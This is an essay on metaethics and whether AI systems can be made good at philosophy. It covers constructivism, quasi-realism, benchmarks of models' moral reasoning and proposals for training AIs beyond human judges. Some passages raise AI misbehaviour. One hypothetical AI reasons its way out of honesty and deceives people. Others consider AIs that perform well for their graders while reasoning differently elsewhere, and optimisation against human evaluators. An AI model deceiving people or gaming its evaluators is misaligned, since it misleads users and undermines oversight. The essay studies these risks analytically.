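Street, who makes an evolutionary argument against moral realism, has a more demanding account, which she calls constructivism. Her 2008 definition, quoted by Guardo in *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*, is in effect that something is a reason for you to act if the judgement that it is one withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of your other judgements about reasons. Guardo calls the view subjectivist because your reasons then depend on what you happen to value. *Constructivism about Reasons (Part 3)* (2010), a blog post on Street's paper, describes moral reasons in the same way.

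On this view, a judgement is mistaken if your other judgements would condemn it, whether or not you have noticed. Suppose one colonist thinks that nobody should suffer for other people's entertainment, but approves of the monument, which people visit mainly for fun. Her approval is a mistake by her own standards, even if it never troubles her. This is close to the kind of mistake Dai needs, since he fears that people whose values have changed for the worse won't see anything wrong.

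*A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism* (2025) argues that an account like this leaves less room for mistakes than it seems to, and that it is really a kind of relativism. On this account, if the colonists' judgements all fit together, they have made no mistake. Street accepts this consequence. Philosophers often challenge her with Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly consistent Caligula who wants only to make others suffer, and she grants that he would have reason to torture people.

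The account also has trouble with people whose judgements conflict. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* argues that Street must deny that such people have any reason to choose any of their options. Before Ruth reflects, she is inclined to think that no crowd of barely happy minds could be better than ten billion very happy ones, and that no number of happy minds could be worse than ten billion in torment. If she can find no theory that keeps both judgements, each fails by the standard of the other. She would then have no reason to choose either the trillion minds or the ten billion very happy ones, which seems wrong when either would be better than torment.

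One of Parfit's puzzles shows what happens when standards change over time. He imagined a man who cares about his future like anyone else, except that he never cares what will happen to him on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday to avoid a headache on Wednesday. On one reading that Street considers, his preferences change at midnight, so that on Tuesday he regrets the choice, and his earlier and later selves are effectively in conflict. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) objects that changing preferences complicate the case, and proposes another reading.

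The colony's founders would have fought to stop the monument, and the last generation would fight to keep it. On Street's view, neither group needs to be mistaken. But the founders have a reason, by their own standards, not to start a process that leads to the monument. So people today can have reason to be careful about a Long Reflection even if nobody at the end of it would have reason to regret it.

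### What an improved outlook would reject

The philosopher Simon Blackburn thinks moral judgements are more like attitudes of approval and disapproval than descriptions of moral facts. He still wants to keep ordinary talk of moral truth and error, a project he calls quasi-realism. On his view, someone who says the monument would be wrong even if everybody approved of it is condemning the monument, including in a world where everybody approves. So a quasi-realist can say the colonists are mistaken without adding "by our standards".

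The colonists can say the same about us. It is harder to explain what people mean when they think they might be wrong themselves. Blackburn's answer starts from qualities he admires, such as information, imagination, maturity and coherence. He knows that a lack of them gives other people bad opinions, and he can't assume he is exempt. To worry that he is mistaken is to worry that he would give up his opinion if he improved in these ways. For example, a slave owner who admires imagination might change his mind if he could imagine being a slave.

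Egan, in *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error*, calls a belief stable if the believer would keep it through any change they saw as an improvement to themselves. On Blackburn's account, if I think my own belief is stable, I seem unable to think it might still be wrong. Yet I can think that about another person's stable belief, because I needn't share their starting point. I would then have a guarantee against fundamental moral error that nobody else has.

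Blackburn replied that Egan had confused changes that are improvements with changes that the believer would regard as improvements. Ridge (2015), in *I Might Be Fundamentally Mistaken*, accepts the point but thinks Blackburn hasn't explained what it is to think "I might be fundamentally wrong". Ridge's answer is that the challenge conflates "could" with "would". Roughly, I can be confident that no improvement would change my mind and still admit that any acceptable way of weighing the evidence leaves room for error. *Gibbardian Humility* (2014) instead examines what is bad about being smug.

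Ridge also points out that "stable" is ambiguous, and the ambiguity matters a lot for a Long Reflection. The colony's founders believed that a monument of agony would be wrong. We can ask whether that belief would survive any series of changes that count as improvements:

- by the standards that the founders had at the start,
- by the standards that people have at each step, when they take it, or
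- by the standards that people have at the end.

The founders' belief is unstable in the second and third senses, because each generation approved of its own step and the last generation approves of them all. It may still be stable in the first sense, if no founder would have counted those steps as improvements. Ridge prefers the second sense, because only a belief that is stable in that sense leaves the believer no rational way to abandon it. But anyone who wants to call the colony's thousand years of change corruption has to use the first sense.

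A drawback of the first sense is that it ties the future to whatever people admire today. Aristotle's contemporaries might have accepted the steps that led to the abolition of slavery if they admired imagination and information enough to listen to slaves. If they wouldn't have accepted those steps, abolition would have failed the same standard that the colony fails.

### Human-like philosophy

Carlsmith is more interested in the method people use than in the verdict they reach. He wants AIs to do "human-like philosophy", meaning the kind that humans would endorse on reflection. He avoids the word "correct" because he thinks there may be no objectively right way to extend human concepts to new cases, at least in ethics.

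His example is the use of pigs in medical experiments. People with different values disagree about it, but even people with the same values might extend their concepts differently and reach different verdicts. They may still care about one way of extending those concepts because it is, in some sense, "ours", even if they can't describe it.

Suppose an AI decides that cruelty requires a victim with a nervous system, so no one can be cruel to a simulated mind. If we would reject that step on reflection, the AI has made a mistake in Carlsmith's sense, even if it has all the facts about simulated minds and its logic is sound. He suggests that teaching an AI to avoid such mistakes may be more like bringing it up in a culture than teaching it mathematics.

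It is unclear whether the colonists departed from human-like philosophy, since they are human and endorse their own reasoning. One reader of Carlsmith's essay remarked that humans also produced worldviews like that of the Aztecs, so the set of human-like philosophies could be very large. Carlsmith could answer that the standard is what we would endorse, not what some humans would. On that standard, the colonists failed, though they did not fail by their own.

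When people's reflection goes wrong, it may be impossible to tell whether their method or their starting point was to blame. Carlsmith grants that when two philosophers apply a concept differently, it isn't always clear whether they began with different concepts or refined the same one in different ways. Our own verdict "on reflection" may also depend on the order in which we encounter the arguments.

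An anti-realist can oppose the colonists without calling them mistaken, just as a parent can dread a child growing up cruel without believing that cruelty is objectively wrong. If people today care about what happens to minds in the distant future, they already have a reason to prevent the monument, and much of Dai's objection requires only that. In the discussion of *The Long (Self-)Correction*, he fears a wrong destination "according to true normativity or actually competent reflection", and the second standard needn't be a realist one.

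The accounts give less support to the other reason to defer, that our own standards may be bad. MacAskill used Aristotle to argue that people today probably hold some view as bad as the defence of slavery. On each account, we can be wrong to hold such a view if we have missed a fact, contradicted ourselves, or failed to take a step we would endorse. But if our standards are monstrous yet consistent and well informed, only a realist, or someone who doesn't share them, can say that we are wrong.

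### Is there a number to factor?

In 2026 two readers of *The Long (Self-)Correction* argued about whether reflection is a search for something that already exists. Caleb Biddulph thought that a person's "true values" could differ from the result of any reflection process the person endorses. He assumed only that people mean something when they talk about their true values, not that there is an objective moral truth.

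His analogy involved a 2,048-bit number (about 600 digits). Someone asks you for its true prime factorisation and lets you reflect on it in any way you like. You soon find that 2 and 7 divide it, but after a century of computing you have found no other prime factors. You propose 2 × 7 × A, where A is the huge remaining number.

The questioner tells you that this is wrong and suggests dividing by another large number, B. You find that B divides the number exactly, so your answer was incomplete. You propose 2 × 7 × B × C, which is also wrong. The questioner then offers more information, but hypnotizes you while presenting it, and you come to sincerely believe that the answer is 2 × 2.

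Biddulph argues that even the best process you can think of may miss something crucial, and that you would hope it could tell helpful information from harmful information. In the hypnosis example, you thanked the questioner for the pocketwatch. But you could check B by dividing, and anyone who hadn't been hypnotised could have told you that 2 × 2 is 4.

The other reader, a self-described moral anti-realist, replied that a number has its prime factorisation whatever process people use to find it, which is why they can improve their methods. But on a broadly Humean view, which traces a person's reasons back to what that person cares about, the output of the process is itself the goal, and "there's no further goal to reach".

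This is a good reply to the idea that reflection has one fixed answer. Mathematicians have proved that every whole number above 1 has exactly one prime factorisation, but nobody has proved that Ruth's reflection has only one possible outcome. A Humean can still keep other parts of the analogy. The Humean can reject the pocketwatch because hypnosis isn't part of any process that most people would endorse. B has a counterpart too, because Ruth may not have noticed something she can check by arithmetic, that her critical level makes torment better than a large enough crowd of mildly happy minds.

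The Humean reader also conceded that part of Biddulph's argument felt right. They didn't know which process of reflection they would endorse, so picking one was partly an attempt to discover who they were. If so, they could pick the wrong process, and they couldn't trust a result just because the process they picked had produced it.

A third participant in the discussion denied that humans have true values that settle every case. This participant argued that outside familiar circumstances, people construct their values as they go and can often choose how. Biddulph accepted that values could develop in several legitimate ways. He thought a good process should reject slavery and avoid cults, but that it might not matter exactly how libertarian it turned out to be.

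Even without a single right answer, reflection can go wrong by ending outside the range of legitimate answers. Both versions of Ruth might be within that range, and the colony would be outside it. But somebody still has to say where the range ends, and the colonists would draw it to include themselves.

### If our philosophy is only ours

The reader who took up Leahy's suggestion in *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* concluded that AIs could do harm in philosophy even if there is no right way to do it, so people would have to settle which ways of thinking they endorse before relying on them. This assumes that AIs wouldn't arrive at those ways of thinking by themselves.

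Carlsmith suggests why that might be true. Different alien species would plausibly arrive at similar ways of judging whether a new technology is safe, because some ways predict accidents better than others. An AI might pick up such a method while learning other things, or recognise it as the natural one. A method peculiar to humans has neither advantage. A superintelligent AI would certainly know how humans do philosophy, but it might not be inclined to do it that way, just as a historian can know how a medieval court tried witches without wanting to use its methods.

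This reversal changes the earlier calculation, which counted only the cases where realism is true. Suppose that in the other 70% of cases, careful work again has a 20% chance of determining whether AIs reason in ways we endorse, and that 100 units are again at stake. That adds 0.7 × 0.2 × 100 = 14 units to the original 6. The numbers are only illustrative, but with them, most of the reason for care now comes from the cases where anti-realism is true.

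The assumption may be too strong, however. Developers train AIs on human writing, so AIs could pick up human ways of thinking even if no alien would. Carlsmith also thinks it plausible that much of philosophy extends ordinary clear reasoning, logic, and habits that have worked well in other subjects, such as preferring simple theories. The more that is true, the less peculiar our philosophy is to humans. The argument is strongest for ethics, where these general habits settle the fewest questions.

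Leahy described how things could go wrong even if AI were easy to align. Before very powerful AI arrives, people could use weaker systems to spread ideas so aggressively that almost everyone becomes "functionally insane". An aligned AI built afterwards couldn't undo the damage, he wrote, and wouldn't want to. The AI might at least discover that people had gone wrong if there were an objective standard, but if the only standard is what people endorse, damage to people also damages the standard.

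The reader who argued for the reversal also warned that researchers could define intent alignment broadly enough to include this kind of work, then use that definition to justify projects that do none of it.

### Whose philosophy?

A standard based on what "we" would endorse depends on who "we" are. Carlsmith compares the question "whose version of philosophy?" to the long-standing AI alignment question "but aligned to whom?" He takes no position on either, beyond assuming that the answer is a human or a group of humans, and says that much of the problem is the same whoever it is.

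Dai thinks the question is harder than this. In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, he argues that much of human philosophy, and many ways of doing it, must be wrong, because people disagree so much. This is true even within analytic philosophy, the tradition that dominates English-speaking universities, and more so across all the world's traditions. He writes that at present we seem to have to choose between imposing our own tradition on the rest of humanity without its consent and having AIs somehow reproduce the whole range of traditions. Neither option seems acceptable to him, nor does a compromise between them.

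Imposing one tradition would mean imposing the views of very few people. Dai describes his own community, the forum LessWrong, as a "bubble-within-a-bubble" whose members gain status by pointing out where others haven't been careful or sceptical enough. He thinks its members have been lucky enough to find the true form of moral progress, but members of many other traditions believe the same about theirs. Philosophers within a single tradition also disagree about method. Another reader of Carlsmith's essay warned against building reflective equilibrium into the definition of human-like philosophy, and cited critics of that method such as Peter Singer and Jeff McMahan.

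If AIs reproduced every tradition, they would reproduce the errors too. Each person's AI would reason according to that person's tradition, even if that tradition would lead to the colonists' monument. The AIs would also give conflicting advice about star systems that everyone shares.

An anti-realist can resist part of Dai's argument, because disagreement proves that someone is wrong only if there is one right answer. If philosophy is contingent, a Confucian and a utilitarian might disagree forever without either being mistaken. Reproducing both traditions would then be less objectionable. But there would also be less reason to hope that further thought would bring them together, and humanity would still have to decide what to do with the star systems.

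A compromise between traditions has to give each one a weight. Suppose the world has three traditions, with 6 billion, 1.5 billion and 0.5 billion members. The largest would leave the star systems empty, and the other two would fill them with happy minds. The star systems stay empty if every person counts equally, by 6 billion to 2 billion, but are filled if every tradition counts equally, by two to one. Whether to count people or traditions is itself a philosophical question, and the traditions may well answer it differently.

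## Whether AI systems can be made good at philosophy

Even if people agreed on whose philosophy AI systems should follow, someone would still have to build systems that could reason that way and would do so when it mattered. Carlsmith calls these two requirements capability and disposition. An AI has the capability if it is good at the kind of philosophy humans would endorse on reflection, and the disposition if it uses that kind of philosophy when it makes decisions.

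An AI could be good at philosophy without using that skill in its own decisions. It might write an excellent paper on critical levels in population ethics when a philosopher asked for one, and then plan the use of a star system by some cruder method. Another AI might try hard to weigh the arguments as a thoughtful person would, and be bad at it. The first failure would be harder to detect, because the AI would do well on any test of its philosophical skill.

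As with manipulation, Carlsmith expects capability to come by default eventually and worries more about disposition. Further reflection could even make an AI's behaviour worse. In one of his examples, an AI committed to honesty thinks about it more, decides that honesty is misguided or outweighed, and begins to deceive people.

Dai also worries about capability, mainly because of the order in which AIs may acquire their abilities. If they can design new technologies and new AIs long before they can do philosophy well, it won't help much that they would have learned philosophy eventually. Forethought's interview with him discusses this lag of wisdom behind ability in coding, mathematics and science.

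### The case for capability by default

Bentham's Bulldog thinks there is about a 60% chance that the world could, in principle, build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions. His main argument is an analogy with evolution. Solving Newcomb's problem gave no reproductive advantage, but natural selection favoured general intelligence, and some ability to do philosophy came with it. People now know things they can't check, such as that stars still exist after they recede beyond the visible universe. AI developers can aim at philosophical ability directly, so he expects them to do better than evolution did.

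He adds that philosophy needs few experiments, so a million copies of an AI could work on population ethics without the waits for laboratory results that drug development requires. They could also look for better ways to train AIs in philosophy.

The analogy is good evidence that AIs can become about as competent as people. It is weaker evidence that they can answer questions that people can't, and Bentham's Bulldog recognizes this problem. Careful reasoning might only make an AI's beliefs more consistent, leaving it mistaken if it started from mistaken intuitions. Street uses the same evolutionary history to argue that our moral intuitions would match moral facts only by coincidence. Nobody seriously doubts that the distant stars exist, but able philosophers disagree about whether there is a critical level. The example of the stars therefore gives little reason to think that humans have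 a talent AIs could inherit for answering such disputed questions.

Some of Dai's readers made more practical arguments. One expected AIs to learn philosophy from the existing literature and from human ratings of their answers. If they didn't, this reader argued, people would notice and wouldn't give them power, just as nobody would employ an AI mathematician that was bad at mathematics. Another argued that AIs only have to avoid disempowering humanity, because people and AIs could then produce high-quality philosophy on an industrial scale.

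Dai told the first reader that he was quite uncertain and that this left plenty of room for risk. Technology might keep advancing faster than philosophy, so that some people could lock in their present values to show loyalty to a religion or ideology. The comparison with mathematics is also less reassuring than it looks, because the reason people can notice a bad mathematician doesn't apply to philosophers.

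### What a proof checker does

In mathematics, a computer can check whether an argument works. Take VP ≠ VNP, a statement about how hard it is to compute two quantities from a square table of numbers. If the top row is a, b and the bottom row is c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. The number of additions and multiplications needed for the determinant grows only as a polynomial in the size of the table. According to VP ≠ VNP, the difference in sign makes the permanent much harder to compute for large tables, and no method keeps the number of operations polynomial.

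If an AI proves a mathematical statement such as VP ≠ VNP, it can write the proof for Lean, a program that checks whether each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Someone who runs Lean doesn't have to trust the company that built the AI, or be nearly as good at mathematics as the AI. They do have to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians meant by VP ≠ VNP, but this is far less work than finding the proof.

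In the star systems case, a program could also confirm that totalism ranks a trillion minds with a welfare of 1 each above ten billion with a welfare of 50 each, and that any critical level above zero has the consequence that shocked Ruth. But it couldn't determine whether she should give up the critical level.

In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, a Google DeepMind study, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) extracted 185 candidate moral dilemmas from classic novels for training an AI. They used a logic solver to check that a character could fulfil either of two duties but not both, and 156 candidates passed. The solver could establish that the duties conflicted, but not which should take priority.

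A proof checker is also useful in training. An AI can attempt a huge number of proofs and learn from those that pass, and a bad proof will fail however eloquent it is. Philosophy has no equivalent. Carlsmith grants that ethics may be harder in this respect than other subjects with slow feedback. An AI being trained to predict distant events can practise on short-term forecasts, and one being trained to judge the safety of new systems can practise on low-stakes launches. In ethics, people can learn which opinions later became popular, but not whether those opinions were right.

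### Proposing, judging and changing

Dai's model of philosophical reasoning in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* gives a more specific reason to expect a lag. In the model, philosophers propose arguments, evaluate them, and carry a hidden state that past arguments update. He bases the model on a comparison with Schmidhuber's machine. Suppose you train a program to copy such a machine from everything it prints. If the machine also keeps private notes, its printed output may not tell you enough. And if you don't understand how the machine works, you can't tell whether your copy will keep agreeing with it on new problems.

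The stopped clock case illustrates all three parts. Someone thought of a case like it, other philosophers judged that the woman didn't know the time, and afterwards they tested every new theory of knowledge by looking for lucky guesses. Developers can pay for more judgements, but they can't as easily buy another argument as good as Gettier's or a record of how philosophers' thinking changed. This is why Dai thinks training can capture evaluation but probably not the other two parts.

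AI systems' recent discoveries in mathematics weaken part of this argument, since a shortage of examples evidently doesn't stop AI from proposing new ideas. But a checker could throw out the bad ideas in mathematics, while in philosophy the system would have to rely on learned evaluation, which might be much less safe than it sounds.

Suppose an AI judge rates arguments well but mistakes one bad argument in every 10,000 for a brilliant one. Someone who shows it a hundred ordinary arguments has about a 1% chance of seeing such a mistake. A system that searches a million arguments for the highest rated will find about a hundred of them at the top of its list. Dai mentioned precautions against this in 2019. In his reply to Carlsmith, he wrote that human evaluations don't seem safe either when something with superhuman ability is optimising against them.

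### Did the hands get better?

Dai's *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (2024) compared the problem to a well-known weakness of image generators, which could paint a beautiful landscape but give a person six fingers or two thumbs on one hand. Hands take many positions and are often hidden behind objects. They also fill only a small part of most photographs, so the training data contained few good examples.

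Dai argued that philosophy shares most of these problems. Good examples are scarce, they make up a small share of the training data, and a lot of the text that people call philosophy doesn't help. But hands have advantages that philosophy lacks. Their anatomy is well understood, almost anyone can spot a bad one at a glance, and developers can always photograph more. Dai therefore thought that hands would turn out not to be very hard, but he was not confident that the same was true of philosophy.

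Dai was right about hands. In a later comment he wrote that image generators had become much better at drawing them, but that leading AI models still couldn't count fingers. Shown a picture with eight fingers, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all answered ten, and ChatGPT 4o answered twelve. Those models date from 2025 or earlier, so the result is little evidence of what AI can do now. The improvement in drawing shows that a notorious weakness can disappear within a few years. But hands seem to have improved for the reasons Dai gave, and philosophy still lacks those advantages, so the improvement may not weaken his comparison.

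John Wentworth's comment on the post has held up better than the finger counting. He suspected that the landscapes were just as bad as the hands, and that people are more sensitive to errors in hands. Dai replied that no human artist who could paint such landscapes would get the number of fingers wrong. If Wentworth was right, philosophy may resemble the landscapes. An AI's arguments could have as many faults as the early hands, and readers might admire them because they have no instinct for what is wrong.

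Another reader distinguished between good examples being hard to collect and people not knowing which examples are good. Dai gave some credence to each explanation for the missing data. Developers could solve the first problem with money, but the second is the metaphilosophical problem itself.

### What tests of current models show

Few tests measure this kind of reasoning, and most are recent. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, October 2026) calls its own test a first step. Meanwhile, the philosopher Dan Kaufman complains in Leiter Reports' *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers* (2026) that some academic philosophers are embracing AI in their research.

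*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest comparison with experts. The researchers collected 951 critiques of short texts on subjects such as ethics, decision theory and the philosophy of mind, and rated each from 0 to 1 on its overall quality and several specific qualities. They rated critiques rather than trying to decide which philosophical positions are true because they thought people would find it easier to agree on how well a critique works.

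One text claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. It argues that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and that Bertie therefore ought to marry Madeline. A critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". The critique is mistaken because that premise only reports what she believes. The moral claim is hidden in the second premise, which implies that people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. Three experts gave the critique overall ratings of 0, 0 and 0.05, while Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9.

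On average the models did much better than this. Cooper had rated nearly all the critiques, and three other experts rated between 103 and 209 of the same ones. Their ratings differed from hers by an average of 0.14 to 0.16, on a measure that combines the different qualities. The ratings of GPT-5, the best model tested, differed from hers by 0.20 to 0.21 on the same critiques, slightly more than the other experts' did. More capable models generally did better, which supports the view that philosophical skill comes with general ability. Today's leading models came out later and would probably score higher.

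Reasoning at length before answering helped Claude Opus 4.1 slightly and made Claude Sonnet 4 slightly worse. Cooper and colleagues guess that developers train this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and code, where answers are easy to verify, and that it doesn't carry over to philosophy, as Dai would expect.

The experts also spent seven or eight hours discussing 52 of the critiques, and ended with only three large disagreements. Some agreed on how strong a critique was despite disagreeing about its conclusion. This is encouraging, but the experts were a small group who worked on the project together, and people from another philosophical tradition might have rated the critiques differently. One of the remaining disagreements was about how compelling an intuition was, and the two versions of Ruth differ in the same way.

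Tests of moral reasoning give a less clear result. For *MoReBench* (2025), 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for good reasoning about 1,000 dilemmas. A criterion might require a model to mention a certain stakeholder or explain how it weighed two duties. An AI judge checked models' written reasoning on 500 of the dilemmas. The models met roughly four fifths of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, but fewer than half of those about the logic of weighing considerations against each other. Their scores barely correlated with their results on tests of mathematics, code or general reasoning.

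Zhu and Lazar (2026) argued in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that the test underrated the models. They gave models the philosophers' task of writing criteria for a dilemma, and found that the criteria from three leading models covered 84–89% of the human ones. They also judged that 44% of the human criteria were narrower than the test's instructions allowed. When AI models rewrote those criteria in more general terms, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

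It seems that models can list what matters in an ordinary dilemma. But LLaMA 3.2 3B, a tiny model by current standards, covered 81% of the human criteria, so the task may not be very demanding. Zhu and Lazar accept that such criteria can't fully show whether a recommendation follows from the reasoning before it. The criteria also don't show whether the recommendation is right. *MoReBench* asked experts to write good arguments for opposite conclusions about the same dilemmas, and the two sets scored almost the same, 0.53 and 0.55. A fair test of reasoning should score them about equally, but this means a model could get full marks and still give the wrong answer about which minds should fill the star systems.

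The models are also inconsistent. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen (2026) analysed 129,156 judgments by four models on dilemmas that people might bring to an adviser. Superficial changes to the text reversed 7.5% of verdicts, only slightly more than the share that changed when the models were asked the same thing again. Retelling the story from another point of view reversed 24.3%, even though the facts of the conflict stayed the same.

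These figures don't show that models are less steady than people. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment, the share of philosophers who rated the acts in two cases the same differed by 21 percentage points depending on the order of the cases. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) says it is unsettled whether such effects are larger in models than in humans. The comparison is difficult because a model can answer each version of a question with no memory of the other, and a person can't.

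### Training on the best human philosophy

Carlsmith's plan uses much the same tools that developers would use for other hard-to-check subjects. Applied to manipulation, which worries him most, it would go roughly like this:

1. Developers collect examples of excellent human reasoning. He would prefer people dealing with live cases, such as a doctor deciding how to describe a risk to a frightened patient, to academic papers.
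2. They also train related skills, including logic, the humility of good forecasters, and the sensitivity to language that one finds in literature.
3. Excellent human judges rate the AI's reasoning, including reasoning better than they could have produced themselves.
4. When the reasoning becomes too hard for unaided people, other AIs help them to judge it, an approach called scalable oversight.
5. Researchers study how AIs behave in new situations. They might let an AI reflect on its values, or even modify itself, in a contained setting, and see what happens.
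6. They also examine the process inside the AI, and don't rely only on its answers.
7. AIs help with all of this.

The result would be an AI that extends human concepts in ways people would endorse, with some evidence that it also does so outside the tests. That evidence would come mostly from the fifth and sixth steps, because an AI that knew what its judges wanted could do well on the other steps without intending to reason that way elsewhere.

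The plan depends on human judgement being good enough to guide it, at least with help from AI. Most of Dai's objections target this assumption. He thinks human ratings are slow and expensive and have no ultimate standard behind them. Judging by public reports, scalable oversight has been underwhelming, and philosophy may be especially difficult for it. He also fears that an AI could look competent while missing important parts of human philosophy, such as the hidden state in his own model.

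The disease case shows the same difficulty on a smaller scale. In that case, 32% of philosophers chose the gamble under one wording and 79% under the other. An AI trained on both sets of answers would learn that slightly more than half of philosophers favour the gamble. That would remove the bias towards either wording, but the average wouldn't be a judgement that anyone had thought through. Developers would need to know how philosophers ought to answer when they see both descriptions at once, and ratings alone don't provide that.

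Carlsmith's plan aims for whatever humans would endorse on reflection, so it doesn't assume realism about philosophy. But it does assume that reflection would lead to a single answer. Ruth may reach either of two answers, depending on which argument she hears first, and developers would have to choose between them or train the AI to leave the choice to her.

### The ladder

Bentham's Bulldog proposes a way to get further than human judges can, based on the observation that recognising good philosophy is easier than producing it. Many people can see that Derek Parfit was an outstanding philosopher but could not write as he did.

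Human philosophers would write tests and grade AIs on them, and developers would adjust the AIs until they were somewhat better than the philosophers. Those AIs would grade the next generation, which would grade the one after that. At each stage the graders would reward skill at reasoning, whether or not they agreed with the conclusion. Developers could also repeat the process with different AIs and trust the answers on which the resulting AIs agreed.

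Using each generation of AI to help train a better one works only if each generation can recognise reasoning a little better than its own and errors don't accumulate. Suppose the graders have a 95% chance of choosing the better AI in each generation, and otherwise choose one that only sounds better. The chance of no mistakes in ten generations is 0.95^10, or about 60%. An early mistake also makes the later graders worse. In mathematics, a proof checker could catch the error in the next generation, but most philosophical questions have no comparable check.

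The DeepMind study is a small-scale trial of something similar, because the model graded itself. The researchers asked Gemma-4 4B, a small model, to argue about the 156 dilemmas from novels as a Kantian, a utilitarian or a follower of one of three other theories. Each time, it wrote eight answers and compared them in pairs, in both orders, and training rewarded the answers it preferred. Before training, when the model gave a consistent verdict on pairs of human-written arguments, it usually chose the one that people had rated higher. The table shows how training changed its performance on other tests.

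| What the test measures | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changes its moral verdict when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Sides with the narrator of a conflict, whichever side is narrating | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the way the user has framed the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became more decisive after training. It wrote "must" and "should" more often, hedged less, and was much less affected by the order of the options. But its moral judgement didn't improve, and it got slightly worse on the fables, the one test with clear right answers. It also judged arguments less consistently. Swapping the order of two human-written arguments changed its preference on 38.5% of pairs, up from 29.9% before training.

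The result doesn't refute the ladder, because the experiment used a small model that graded itself, with no cleverer successor. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues also point out that they trained with only one kind of judge. But the result does show how a ladder could seem to work, since anyone who measured only consistency would have seen a clear improvement.

Fin Moorhouse, interviewing Bentham's Bulldog for Forethought, doubted that repeated self-evaluation works as well as the ladder requires. They also discussed whether people could tell if an AI was superhuman at philosophy, and whether graders who reject moral conclusions that seem weird to them could lock in something mediocre. Rewarding skill regardless of conclusions is supposed to prevent this. But Bentham's Bulldog would count a sufficiently wrong conclusion, such as that the Earth is flat, as evidence of bad reasoning. Graders in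 ancient Athens might have treated the conclusion that slavery was wrong the same way.

An anti-realist could accept the ladder as a way to make AIs better at finding objections and drawing distinctions, but would have less reason to rely on convergence between ladders. If philosophical questions have independently correct answers, agreement between very different AIs is some evidence that they have found them. Otherwise, agreement might only mean that the AIs learned from the same human writing.

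### Choosing methods by their record

The researcher Carl Shulman proposes using questions people can check to decide which AIs to trust on questions they can't. As Bentham's Bulldog describes the plan, developers would train several superintelligent AIs with different "epistemic constitutions", or rules for forming beliefs. One might rely heavily on intuitions about particular cases, another on simple general principles, and a third might demand a closer fit with the data. The AIs would then compete on checkable questions in mathematics, physical science and forecasting. People would put the questions they can't check to the winner, or a mixture of the best few.

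Suppose one AI system predicted next year's events and the results of experiments better than all its rivals. Its judgment that certain simulated minds can feel would then be far better evidence than a human philosopher's opinion. If Williamson is right that philosophy is one science among others, the methods that work best in the other sciences should also do well in philosophy.

The plan depends on good methods transferring from checkable questions to moral ones. Bentham's Bulldog grants that they might not, because skill on checkable questions could mostly consist of finding the simplest theory that fits the data, while answering moral questions well might depend on starting with the right intuitions. He hopes superintelligent AIs would at least avoid common human errors, such as failing to grasp very large numbers.

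The existing evidence on transfer is weak and mixed. Moral reasoning scores in *MoReBench* were unrelated to scores in mathematics and code, though Zhu and Lazar's criticism makes those scores hard to interpret. Cooper and colleagues found that models with stronger general capabilities judged philosophical arguments better, but that extra reasoning didn't help. These results compare today's models with one another, whereas Shulman's plan would compare reasoning methods among much stronger AIs that might otherwise be alike.

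Another difficulty would remain even if AIs improved, because a test with checkable answers can only separate methods that answer its questions differently. Suppose two AIs reason identically except about Ruth's two arguments. One distrusts its shock at the enormous crowd of barely happy minds, and the other distrusts its shock at the preference for torment. They would make the same forecasts and prove the same theorems, so they would tie for the top score. Yet one would recommend a trillion minds with a welfare of 1, and the other ten billion with a welfare of 50.

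A mixture of the two might suggest a compromise, but people would still have to decide how to weigh them, with no record to go by. The plan therefore seems much more useful for consciousness than for population ethics. It also relies more on realism than the other proposals do, because an anti-realist has no reason to think that skill at forecasting gives an AI authority over whether a critical level exists. An anti-realist might still ask the winner to predict what Ruth would value after reflection, which is at least partly a factual question, but the answer could be that it depends on the order.

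Bentham's Bulldog suggests using several of these proposals and trusting the results where they agree. This would be sensible, but the proposals would share some errors if the same companies trained all the AIs on much the same text. One reader of his essay predicted that an AI far smarter than any human would say that moral realism is false, and that philosophers like Bentham's Bulldog would refuse to accept it. The AI's supporters could point out that no one had a better record on the questions people could check, but the philosophers could reply that moral realism was not one of those questions.

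## Unsolved philosophy as a reason to fund philosophy research now

Nearly every plan for making AI good at philosophy starts with human work. People have to write the tests, choose the human judges, and decide what an AI should learn from philosophers whose answers to the disease case depend on its wording. Even Bentham's Bulldog, who thinks philosophical skill may come with superintelligence by default, wants developers to train AIs out of sloppy philosophical answers and design tests of philosophical ability. The case for funding this work now is that the questions matter a great deal, very few people work on them, and the results may be needed before AI systems do most of the world's thinking.

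### Why almost nobody joined Dai

In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, Dai wrote that he had listened to all the recent podcasts on AI risk he could find, and that nobody had brought up the philosophical competence of AI. His interests had moved from science to metaphilosophy in four steps, and he thought each step lost 90–99% of the people who had reached the previous one. At 95% per step, about six of every million people interested in science would reach metaphilosophy.

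Curiosity alone was never going to bring many people to metaphilosophy, but Dai had expected AI to bring more. He described the positions of four people he knew, mostly from private conversations and without giving their names:

- Person A is fairly confident about how advanced AI will arrive. The first such AI will have a big lead, and if it is aligned, it can quickly make digital copies of human minds and leave the philosophical questions to them.
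- Person B thinks it won't be very hard to make AI philosophically competent. B has an unpublished idea that they are pretty sure will work, but is too busy to publish or discuss it.
- Person C keeps metaphilosophy at the back of their mind while working on other parts of AI safety.
- Person D thinks the subject is important and too neglected, but that they personally are better suited to working on intent alignment.

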